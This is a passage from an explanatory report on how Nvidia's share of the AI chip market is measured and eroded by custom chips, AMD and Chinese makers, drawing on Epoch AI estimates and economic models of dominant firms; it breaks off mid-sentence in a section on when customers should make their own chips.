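# How a dominant AI chip supplier loses market share, and why its accounts show the loss late

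## What does Nvidia sell, and who is trying to replace it?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the specialised chips that train and run the world's AI models. Almost every large technology company buys them, and several now design their own chips to use alongside Nvidia's or instead of them. AMD, many startups and a group of Chinese manufacturers are competing for the same business. The market has grown so quickly that Nvidia can lose market share and still sell more every quarter, which is why its accounts are slow to show the loss.

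Nvidia and its rivals compete to sell accelerators, chips for the large matrix calculations that AI models need. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. A computer produces each word of an answer by multiplying its input by one grid of weights after another, which takes billions of small multiplications. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of powerful cores that work through instructions largely in order. The multiplications inside a matrix don't depend on each other, so a chip with tens of thousands of simpler cores can do them side by side and finish far sooner. Nvidia and AMD sell a programmable type of accelerator called the graphics processing unit, or GPU. It descends from chips for video games, which repeat one calculation for every pixel on the screen.

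Nvidia was founded in 1993 and says it invented the GPU in 1999. In 2006 it released CUDA, a platform for programming its GPUs for graphics and other computing. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest; Nvidia, whose annual filing is the source for these dates, calls that win the "Big Bang" moment of AI. The company released its first GPU with Tensor Cores, circuits for AI arithmetic, in 2017, and in 2020 it bought the networking equipment maker Mellanox so that it could also sell the links between chips. When the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a rush for computing power, Nvidia had a new chip to sell, the H100, and a decade of AI researchers' code already ran on its hardware. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. Google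 had its own accelerators by then, but almost no one else training a large model had a practical alternative to Nvidia. Jensen Huang, a co-founder, ran the company throughout this period and stepped down as chief executive in 2026; the finance chief, Colette Kress, is filling the post for now, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

### Training and inference

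Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's weights. The developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or other data, measures after each batch how far off its predictions were, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. One training run can occupy many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Inference uses the finished model to calculate answers, with the weights fixed. A single request takes little computation, but requests keep coming, and the total computation grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Newer models produce much longer answers because they first write out long stretches of intermediate reasoning.

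NVIDIA (2026) wrote in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that inference had overtaken training as the dominant workload. The consulting firm Deloitte projected that inference would make up two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), a survey of the chips that Nvidia's customers design for themselves.

Inference is easier than training to move off Nvidia's chips. A laboratory that trains new models changes its methods often and wants chips that it can reprogram. A company that serves the same few models to hundreds of millions of people can justify designing a chip around them. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta uses its own MTIA chips for inference on Facebook and Instagram, and Nvidia's GPUs to train its most advanced models. However, Broadcom, which helps large companies produce their own accelerators,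 says customers use them for training as well as inference, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*.

### Why the rack matters more than the chip

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per weight. So at least four Rubin GPUs have to share the weights, and in practice the number is much higher, since the chips also need memory for the data they are working on and have to serve many users at once. Chips that share a model must pass intermediate results to one another at every step, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for data.

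The speed of the links therefore limits the speed of the whole machine, and links are fastest over short distances. According to the specifications compiled in *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026), each Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with other GPUs in its own rack, the cabinet that holds them, but only 1.6 terabits a second with GPUs in another rack. A byte is eight bits, so the connection inside the rack is eighteen times as fast.

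Nvidia responds by designing the whole rack as one machine. Its current top product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, began production shipments in the summer of 2026 and holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Vera CPUs. Nvidia's NVLink switches let any GPU in the rack communicate directly with any other, and the 72 chips behave as a single accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Customers end up running the rack Nvidia designed, but Nvidia doesn't always sell it whole. It sells "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules", and Epoch AI notes that most revenue from Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, came from subsystems such as circuit boards and trays, which server makers then built into finished machines.

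A challenger now has to match Nvidia's whole rack, including its links, cooling and software, where a good chip might once have been enough. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, list rival systems from Amazon and AMD and note that Google's chips worked at rack scale before Nvidia's first such product, the Blackwell-based GB200. Nvidia, in its annual report, calls the Blackwell generation the world's first rack-scale system, but Google seems to have the stronger claim to being first. Google's current design links up to 9,216 chips into one installation.

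### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs circuits, software and racks but owns no chip factories. At the start of 2026, about 31,000 of its 42,000 employees worked in research and development. It sells merchant chips, which any buyer can order on the open market. A custom chip, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, is an accelerator designed by or for one large buyer. The trade press also calls custom chips ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) or XPUs, which is Broadcom's term.

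A cloud company that wants a custom chip knows its own workloads well, but it usually hires a design partner to prepare its design for volume production and arrange the manufacturing. Merchant suppliers like Nvidia do this work themselves. Broadcom and Marvell have roughly 95% of the design-partner business between them, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom has worked with Google on seven generations of TPU since 2014, and Marvell is Amazon's partner on Trainium and Microsoft's on its Maia chip.

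The next step is the foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nearly every chip designer in this report uses Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Epoch AI credits with about 90% of the world's most advanced chip production. Nvidia also uses Samsung. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into logic dies, the pieces that do the calculating. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, needs two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Many dies that large are faulty, and Epoch AI's cost model assumes that around 60% work.

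The dies need memory that can supply them with weights fast enough to keep them busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, consists of vertical stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. It is by far the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of that cost to memory and less than 15% to the logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

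Advanced packaging then joins the dies and memory into one unit. TSMC's process for this, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts them close together on a shared base with extremely fine wiring. The step is delicate, and if the finished package fails its test, Nvidia also loses the dies and memory inside it.

Packaging and memory limited the supply of accelerators in 2025 more than logic dies did. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. The estimates rely on analysts' reports and company filings because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even if they were off by a fair amount. Nvidia and most of its challengers are therefore competing for the same scarce inputs from the same few suppliers, and a customer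 who wants to replace Nvidia's chips with its own still has to find packaging and memory for them.

TSMC makes the dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. Nvidia says manufacturing lead times for some products have stretched beyond a year. Nvidia's sales in a quarter therefore depend on orders it placed at least a quarter earlier.

Server makers build the packaged chips into trays and racks with power supplies, cooling and cables. Nvidia pays companies including Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron to assemble and test its products. Server makers can also be Nvidia's customers, buying its boards and selling complete machines under their own contracts.

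The racks end up with data-centre owners, the largest of which are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia's recent filings call them "AI clouds". AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are at the end of the chain and rent much of the computing power they use. The boundaries between these groups shift. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming hyperscalers (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). The same summer, Nvidia moved an unnamed customer from its AI-cloud category to its hyperscale one because the customer's business had changed.

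### Who pays whom

Suppose a small AI company rents Nvidia GPUs from a neocloud. The neocloud bought its machines from a server maker, which bought boards and trays from Nvidia. Nvidia, in turn, paid TSMC, the memory makers and the assemblers. Bigger buyers can skip the server maker. Nvidia counts cloud providers and AI developers among both its "direct customers", who buy from it, and its "indirect customers", who buy through another company.

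If the same small company rents Google's TPUs, its money goes to Google, Google pays Broadcom, and Broadcom pays TSMC. Nvidia normally receives nothing. It has tried to keep a place in such systems with NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's links. Amazon has announced that its forthcoming Trainium4 will support NVLink Fusion.

Nvidia knows for certain only who bought from it directly. It estimates indirect customers' purchases from order information, product specifications and internal sales data. It reports revenue by the country where the direct customer is headquartered, so equipment that passes through a Taiwanese server maker to a data centre in Texas counts as a Taiwanese sale. AI developers that rent computing from cloud companies are even further removed from Nvidia. In its annual report, Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed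 a "meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, without giving a name or figure. If a developer like that moved its work to TPUs, the cloud company would notice first, and Nvidia might not find out until the cloud company cut its next order.

Neoclouds and young AI developers often can't borrow enough to build what they want, so Nvidia has begun to back them with its own credit, taking on part of the risk that its customers can't pay. NVIDIA (2026), its quarterly filing of August, describes agreements under which neoclouds buy its equipment and Nvidia commits to rent computing power from them, typically for six years. The neoclouds may sell that capacity to other customers instead, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. These commitments stood at $36 billion in late July 2026. In August Nvidia also agreed to guarantee part of the lease payments, up to $105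 billion, for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will occupy and that will house Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

### The challengers

Nvidia faces four groups of rivals:

- **Large customers' own chips.** Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta already run accelerators of their own design in their data centres, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom.
- **AMD.** The main other seller of merchant GPUs for data centres offers its Instinct chips to the same buyers as Nvidia and has designed a full rack, Helios, to go with them.
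- **Startups.** Young companies make up part of the 108 suppliers of AI processors counted in 2025 by Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, and Nvidia has itself licensed technology from one of them, Groq, for fast inference.
- **Chinese makers.** Huawei, Cambricon and others sell to a home market from which American export controls, and pressure from Beijing on Chinese buyers, have largely excluded Nvidia.

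The members of the first group are also among Nvidia's best customers. Nvidia names Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft as competitors in its annual report, but expects their cloud businesses to be among the first to install its Vera Rubin racks.

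## What is Nvidia's share a share of?

Research firms and journalists put Nvidia's 2026 market share anywhere from about 60% to 95%, mostly because they count different things.

The highest figure for Nvidia's share is for the narrowest market, data-centre GPUs. *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？* (郑, 2026), an article about Nvidia after Jensen Huang in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the research firm Futurum gives Nvidia 95% of this market and AMD about 4.5%. Those shares add up to 99.5% because the figures leave out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which are not GPUs. Nvidia's share would therefore barely change even if Google stopped buying its chips altogether.

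IDC, another research firm, counts revenue from AI chips of all kinds and arrives at about 81%.

A third approach is to count shipments. Google will ship more of its own chips in 2026 than any other cloud company, with growth of over 40%, according to TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike*. The Taiwanese research firm also forecasts that 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026 will contain custom chips, Tom's Hardware reports. The remaining 72% or so includes servers with AMD chips, so Nvidia's share is somewhat lower. TrendForce expects custom chips to grow by 44.6% in the year and merchant GPUs by 16.1%. Based on those rates, custom chips had about 24% in 2025, so they are gaining around four points a year.

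The lowest figures for Nvidia's share are shares of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied 65% of all the AI computing power sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. It counts each chip in H100-equivalents, which are the chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second divided by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) put Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

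Some widely read figures don't fully specify what they measure. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) gives Nvidia about 90% of AI accelerators without naming the figure's publisher or unit. Tom's Hardware gives "approximately 70%" of the AI chip market without defining that market. Neither figure is much use for judging whether Nvidia is losing share, because a later figure could differ only because it counts something else.

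### Why Nvidia's revenue share is higher than its compute share

Gross margin is the part of revenue left after the cost of making the product. A supplier with a high margin collects more money for the same hardware, so its share of revenue is higher than its share of hardware. Huxiu puts Nvidia's margin at 75%, about 20 points above its nearest competitor's.

In an example with invented numbers, chips A and B are equally fast and each cost $5,000 to make. Chip A sells for $20,000, a 75% margin, and chip B sells for $10,000, a 50% margin. If customers buy a million of each, the maker of chip A receives $20 billion of the $30 billion spent. It has 67% of the revenue but supplies 50% of the computing power.

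The real gap is probably wider. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU, or roughly $5,200 per H100-equivalent. It assumes Nvidia receives $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell B200, which has a slightly higher peak speed. That is around $15,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly three times what Google pays for the TPU.

This largely reconciles IDC's figures with Epoch AI's. If Nvidia supplies 65% of the computing power and charges 2.3 times as much per unit as its rivals do on average, its revenue share is 81%. The match is only approximate, since a revenue share covers one period's sales and the 65% covers everything sold since 2022, but both publishers could be right.

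### Chips that their designer never sells

When Google pays Broadcom for TPUs, Broadcom records a sale. Google records capital spending and charges the cost against its profits over the years it uses the chips. When Google uses them to train its models or answer its users' questions, it doesn't sell any TPUs, so no company's accounts show them at the price they would fetch on the open market. If Google rents them out instead, it records the income as cloud revenue, spread over the rental period and mixed in with charges for electricity, buildings and software.

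When revenue counts do include spending on custom chips, the amounts are small next to the computing power they buy. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, out of capital spending of roughly $90 billion. At the estimated price of a seventh-generation TPU, $12 billion buys a million chips. Matching their rated speed would take about 920,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, costing around $34 billion. Google bought a mixture of TPU generations that year, so this comparison is an illustration, not an estimate of what Nvidia lost. The $12 billion would appear in a revenue count that includes Broadcom, but not in one that covers only companies selling finished accelerators.

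Amazon's chips show up even less in sales figures because Amazon does more of the design work itself. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, and it counts one and a half Trainium2s as equivalent to one H100. By those figures, Amazon pays about $6,000 for an H100's worth of rated speed, while Nvidia's average price for an H100 or its successor, the H200, was around $25,000.

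Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs. Those chips barely appear in accelerator sales figures.

Google has begun to sell some of its TPUs as well as using them in its own data centres. Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, of which SemiAnalysis says over 400,000 will be bought outright and over 600,000 rented through Google's cloud. Google's accounts record the bought chips as sales, and the rented ones as capital spending followed by years of rental income. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company first recorded revenue from TPU systems delivered to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026, and expects most of it in 2027, according to the investor Tunguz. As those sales grow, revenue counts will start to include TPUs at a price that includes Google's profit. Nvidia's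 revenue share could then fall a little even if no customer changed suppliers.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells, and Google doesn't publish its TPU volumes at all. Epoch AI works back to the number of chips from the money. For Nvidia it does this in four steps:

1. It takes the revenue that Nvidia reports for "Compute", which leaves out networking equipment. This was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of it came from hardware.
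2. It divides that revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They said, for instance, that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025.
3. It divides the revenue for each model by an estimated average price. For the H100 and H200 in 2025 the range is $22,000 to $30,000.
4. It multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed to get H100-equivalents.

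Nvidia's disclosures allow a check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that the company had shipped four million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and six million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so his figure amounts to three million packages. The model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell packages. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, and Epoch AI hasn't fully explained why. Counting dies instead of packages can double a supplier's apparent volume, so unit sales are comparable across companies only when they use the same definition.

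The TPU estimate takes more steps. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, and its executives said that about 65% of such revenue came from accelerators and the rest from networking chips, which gives $13 billion for accelerators. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of that to Google, based partly on analysts' estimates and partly on the growth in Google's capital spending. It then estimates a price per chip by adding up the cost of the dies, memory, packaging and assembly, and applying an estimated gross margin for Broadcom of 50–65%. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

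The number of TPUs Google gets for its $12 billion depends on Broadcom's margin. Suppose a TPU costs Broadcom $5,000 to make, which is about right for the seventh generation. At a 50% margin, Google pays $10,000 per chip and gets 1.2 million chips. At 65%, it pays about $14,300 and gets 840,000. Broadcom's Hock Tan has rejected a suggestion that the margin was as low as 45–50%, but the company doesn't publish it.

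Epoch AI handles inputs like this with a Monte Carlo simulation. It sets a range for each uncertain quantity, then repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the number of chips. It reports the middle result and an interval that contains 90% of the results. It says most of its intervals extend from the middle estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The method for AMD resembles the one for Nvidia. The Huawei figure relies on other analysts' counts, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025. The Amazon figure now uses the company's February 2026 statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed".

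Amazon's statement led Epoch AI to cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips in March 2026 from about 2.5 million, which it had inferred from the size of Amazon's data centres, to 1.4 million. The 1.1 million chips it removed amount to about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put the world total at just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January, so this correction would by itself raise Nvidia's share by about three points. A revision two months earlier had the opposite effect on Nvidia's share. Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% after experts suggested that Google moves to new TPU generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed.

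If the other makers' true combined total were 1.5 times the estimate and Nvidia's figure were exactly right, Nvidia's share would be 55% rather than 65%. If the others' true total were lower by the same factor, it would be 74%. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors that large are unlikely to run in the same direction for every rival, and Epoch AI has most confidence in its figures for Nvidia. It is still large enough that a change of two or three points between releases is weak evidence of a real shift in share.

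The data leave out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips and those of startups, which makes Nvidia's share look slightly too high. Meta alone has installed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that TPUs sustain about 90% of their rated speed when running transformers, the usual design for language models, while GPUs sustain 70–80%. If that is right, Nvidia's share of useful work is smaller than its share of rated speed. Rated speed can also understate how much newer chips improve inference, and Epoch AI introduced a separate index for this in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

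### Flow and stock

A supplier's share also depends on whether it counts sales in one period, such as a quarter (flow), or everything sold up to a given date (stock). A flow share responds as soon as customers change what they buy, whereas a stock share still includes all their earlier purchases.

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power, of which Nvidia supplied 70. Over the next year the stock triples to 300, and Nvidia supplies 60% of the 200 new units, or 120. It has now supplied 190 of the 300, so its share of the stock has fallen from 70% to 63%, about two-thirds of the way to its 60% share of new sales. If the stock had grown by only 20%, with Nvidia still supplying 60% of the new units, it would have supplied 82 of 120, and its share of the stock would still be 68%.

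The AI chip market is much closer to the case where the stock triples. Total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. Growth in the flow has slowed somewhat since a surge in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by his colleague Josh You, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even at that pace, a supplier's share of the stock follows its share of the flow closely, so a loss of new business should show up in the stock share within a year or two.

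Epoch AI's historical series is not a reliable record of decline in Nvidia's share, because it adds chip designers at different dates. It tracks Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 (with an incomplete entry for late 2022) and the other designers from 2024. Nvidia's share of the stock falls from 100% in early 2022 to 65% by the end of 2025, but it starts at 100% only because no other designer is in the data. Google had been designing TPUs with Broadcom for years by early 2022.

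The fall during 2022 and 2023 therefore combines rivals' real gains with their late addition to the database, and the data can't separate the two. The series is more reliable from 2024. Epoch AI starts its chart of who owns the world's computing power that year because it considers the totals unstable with less than a year of earlier TPU data. Amazon's late start in the database probably matters little, since it seems to have made few chips before then.

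The 65% figure is much more reliable than the 100% figure because the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, so chips sold before 2024 made up only about 9% of the total at the end of 2025. If the database had missed rival chips equal to a third of all the computing power it recorded up to the end of 2023, adding them back would lower Nvidia's share at the end of 2025 by about two points. So Nvidia supplies roughly two-thirds of the stock, but these data are not enough to establish that it lost 35 points in four years.

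Newer data cover Google better than Nvidia. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google TPUs in its quarter to early August 2026. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, with twice the total computing power. The estimate is plausible, since at $12,000 each the chips would cost $9.6 billion, and Broadcom had $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026). In November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported the jump in TPUs but gave no new share for Nvidia.

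If the stock of AI computing power was a little over 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and had grown 3.3-fold in a year, customers bought around 10 million in 2025, or 2.6 million a quarter. Growth of 2.5-fold would take that to between six and seven million a quarter by the middle of 2026. By this rough calculation, the two million H100-equivalents of TPUs would be about 30% of new computing power. Later revisions have changed the starting total, so the estimate can only place the TPU share between a quarter and a third. Nvidia shared the remainder with AMD, Amazon and the Chinese makers.

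### What each measure is good for

| Measure | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of data-centre GPUs | Comparing Nvidia with AMD | Ignores custom chips |
| Revenue share, all accelerators | Seeing who collects the money and can afford the next generation of chips | Gives little weight to chips that buyers obtain near cost |
| Servers or chips shipped | Judging demand for factories, packaging and assembly | Counts a small chip the same as a large one |
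| Compute share, flow | Seeing what customers are choosing now | Depends on estimated prices and rated speeds |
| Compute share, stock | Seeing whose hardware runs today's AI, and which chips programmers write for | Moves more slowly than the flow |

Chip designers reserve packaging capacity before they have chips to sell, so their shares of it give an idea of future output that isn't distorted by prices. For 2026, Nvidia has secured roughly 60% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, Broadcom about 15% and AMD about 11%, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's 60% is much closer to its compute share than to its revenue share. Epoch AI compiles quarterly shares of packaging, memory and logic production for 2024 and 2025.

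Mentions in research papers are a lagging measure of chip use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia's chips will account for about 91% of accelerator mentions in AI papers in 2026. Mentions of TPUs are on course to fall by 7%, even as Google ships far more of them. The largest AI developers publish less of their best work, and researchers who rent computing through a cloud service often don't name the chip. The count is therefore a fair guide to what academics use, but a poor guide to what Google or Anthropic use.

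Counting contracts gives nearly the opposite result. Air Street Press adds up the deals whose size the parties have disclosed in gigawatts, the electrical power the chips will draw. OpenAI has contracted for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 of AMD systems and 10 of custom chips made with Broadcom. That would put Nvidia at 38% of OpenAI's disclosed future capacity, though it remains the largest single supplier. Anthropic has disclosed 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems and 5 of other chips. Most of OpenAI's non-Nvidia capacity doesn't exist yet, and the custom chip had not shipped in volume when Air Street Press made its count in July 2026.

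## Why does a very high share attract challengers?

A company that supplies most of a market can usually charge far more than its products cost to make. This gives competitors a reason to enter, because they can profit by selling the same thing for less. Economists call such a company a dominant firm and the smaller suppliers around it the competitive fringe. They use models to work out what price a dominant firm should charge and why it may choose to let rivals grow.

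### How share limits the price

The economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner published the standard formula for how much a market leader's sales fall when it raises its price in a 1981 article on antitrust cases. Suppose the leader has a share S of the market and raises its price by 1 percent. Total purchases fall by e percent, where e is the elasticity of demand. Rivals can now charge more too, so they expand their output by f percent, where f is their elasticity of supply. They hold 1 − S of the market, so their extra output displaces (1 − S)f percent of all sales. The leader bears both losses, so its own sales fall by (e + (1 − S)f)/S percent.

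The increase pays as long as the extra 1% on the chips the leader still sells is worth more than the profit on the chips it no longer sells. The two are equal when

margin = S / (e + (1 − S)f)

The margin is the fraction of the price above marginal cost, the cost of making one more chip. If e and f are both 1, a leader with 90% of the market loses 1.22% of its sales for each 1% it adds to the price, and its most profitable margin is 82%. With 70% of the market, it loses 1.86% of its sales, and its most profitable margin is 54%. The fall from 90% to 70% therefore cuts the leader's share by less than a quarter but its most profitable margin by about a third.

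The formula fits AI chips badly because it assumes one uniform product with one price and leaves out time. Most buyers of Nvidia's GPUs couldn't simply switch to Google's TPUs. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has estimated that roughly ten outside customers are sophisticated enough to use them, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025). Large buyers negotiate their prices privately, and Google doesn't charge itself Nvidia's price when it uses its own chips.

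The rivals' supply elasticity, f, also changes over time. TSMC allocates its advanced packaging capacity well ahead of time, so AMD or Broadcom can add little output this year however high Nvidia's price goes. If f is zero, a leader with 70% of the market can sustain a 70% margin. If f rises to 3 once rivals have secured more capacity, the best margin at the same share is 37%.

Nvidia's reported gross margin of about 75% is well above what the simple version predicts. With e and f both set to 1 and Epoch AI's estimate of a 65% compute share, the formula gives a margin of 48%. Holding the rivals' supply fixed raises that to 65%. The remaining ten-point gap suggests that customers are less sensitive to price than the example assumes, or don't see other chips as equivalent.

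### Profit now or share later

The leader's share today depends on the prices it charged before. Gaskins (1971), in *Dynamic limit pricing*, built this into a model in which rivals expand faster the further the price stands above their costs:

yearly growth in rivals' sales = K × (price − rivals' cost)

K is a constant that measures how quickly rivals respond. If the leader sets its price at the rivals' cost (the limit price), rivals have no reason to expand. Any higher price earns the leader more now but loses it sales later.

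Some invented numbers show the trade-off. A leader sells a million chips a year that cost it $5,000 each to make, and rivals' chips cost $10,000. For every $1,000 by which the leader's price exceeds their cost, rivals add 20,000 chips a year and take that many sales from the leader. At a price of $20,000 they add 200,000 chips, and at $15,000 they add 100,000. The higher price earns the leader $5 billion more this year, but the leader then loses another 100,000 sales in every later year, which would bring in $1 billion a year in profit at the lower price. A leader that discounts future profits at 10% a year values that loss at $10 billion and should charge $15,000. One that discounts at 25%, perhaps because it expects new technology to upset the market anyway, values it at $4 billion and should charge $20,000.

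In Gaskins's solution, a leader that has lower costs than its rivals and faces few of them at first sets a high price, then gradually lowers it to the limit price, at which rivals stop expanding. The leader ends up with a smaller share, and the rivals keep what they gained. A falling share can therefore be part of the most profitable plan.

*Limit Pricing and Uncertain Entry* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1971) models a leader that doesn't know when a rival will arrive. In the model, the leader's best price before entry is lower when the market is growing faster, because there are more future sales to protect. This seems to favor lower prices at Nvidia, whose market is growing fast.

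Epoch AI's cost estimates suggest why Nvidia hasn't cut its prices. To match what Google pays for the same rated speed in TPUs, Nvidia would have to sell a B200 for about $13,000, roughly a third of its estimated price. Its margin would still be around 50%, since the chip costs about $6,400 to produce, but its profit per chip would fall from about $31,000 to $6,600. To earn the same total, it would need to sell nearly five times as many chips, which is more than TSMC could package. While factories limit sales, a general price cut would reduce profit and add little volume.

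Berck and Perloff (1987), in *The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe*, objected that the rivals in Gaskins's model look only at today's profit. They kept his other assumptions but let rivals foresee all the leader's future prices, and assumed that the leader could commit to those prices. A low-cost leader then eventually drives out every rival without ever charging less than its own cost. In their numerical example, Gaskins's version ends with 50 small rivals. With foresight, there are never more than 21, and all of them have left after 298 periods. The leader's profits are worth 29% more than in Gaskins's version, so it gains by announcing its prices in advance.

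A chip generally takes about four years to go from development to large-scale deployment, according to SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*, so a challenger has to plan to compete with Nvidia products that don't exist when its design begins. Nvidia can discourage entry by promising a much better chip, without cutting the price of its current one. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* reports SemiAnalysis's warning that Nvidia's Rubin generation could wipe out the TPU's cost advantage if Nvidia delivered it as planned. This deterrent has limits, because Nvidia can't commit to prices years ahead. Google and Amazon also keep investing, which suggests that they don't expect Nvidia to drive them out.

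Berck and Perloff also note that antitrust law gives a market leader a reason to let some rivals stay in the market. They cite a survey of American cases, which found that courts commonly inferred monopoly power from shares above 70% and rarely from shares below 50%.

### How fast dominant firms have declined

*The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929* (Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat, 1984) tested the idea that dominant firms give up share deliberately, using the lost share and profit rates of 42 American manufacturers that had once dominated their industries. In the paper's simulations, higher barriers to entry generally led to both higher profits and a slower loss of share. The 42 firms' record largely fitted a policy of giving up share gradually to maximise wealth. This can't establish what the managers intended, since firms that were simply losing to better competitors might show a similar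 pattern.

Other economists, including Geroski and Jacquemin in *Dominant firms and their alleged decline* (1984), doubted that dominant firms usually decline. Later evidence gives them some support. The economist John Kay cites a study of about 50 industrial sectors in the 1980s in which the largest firm lost around 5% of its market share on average. Taken literally, that means a leader with 60% of the market slipped to 57%.

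Brands hold first place for even longer. Golder, Irwin and Mitra identified the leading brands in 125 product categories in seven different years between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leaders lost first place within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product, according to a summary by ARF, an advertising research organisation. Those that lost it almost never regained it.

These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how long a leader would last by luck alone. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, made that comparison using about 23 years of data from 45 Japanese manufacturing industries. His benchmark was a random walk, in which the gap between the top two firms is as likely to widen as to narrow each year. Over 15 years, the second firm overtook the leader in 11 of the 45 industries. The random walk predicted 14.7, with a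 95% range of 9.4 to 18.9, so leaders lasted slightly longer than it predicted, but the difference on that test could be due to chance. In the four most concentrated industries, no rival overtook the leader. The random walk predicted almost no overtaking there either, because the leaders were far ahead and shares moved little.

Rapid innovation didn't consistently displace market leaders. In cash registers, which went from electromagnetic machines to computer networks, shares swung widely as one firm after another gained a technical advantage. Margarine makers also launched new products constantly, but their shares hardly changed because rivals copied every success at once. Sutton concluded that no single mechanism explains the persistence of market leadership across industries.

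None of these studies covers a market growing as fast as the one for AI chips, where buyers can quickly change a supplier's share without scrapping anything. Custom chips are gaining around four percentage points of the AI server market a year, more than the average leader in Kay's example lost.

### When should a customer make its own chip?

A chip design costs the same whether the customer makes a thousand chips or a million. The customer recovers the cost through the saving on each chip, so

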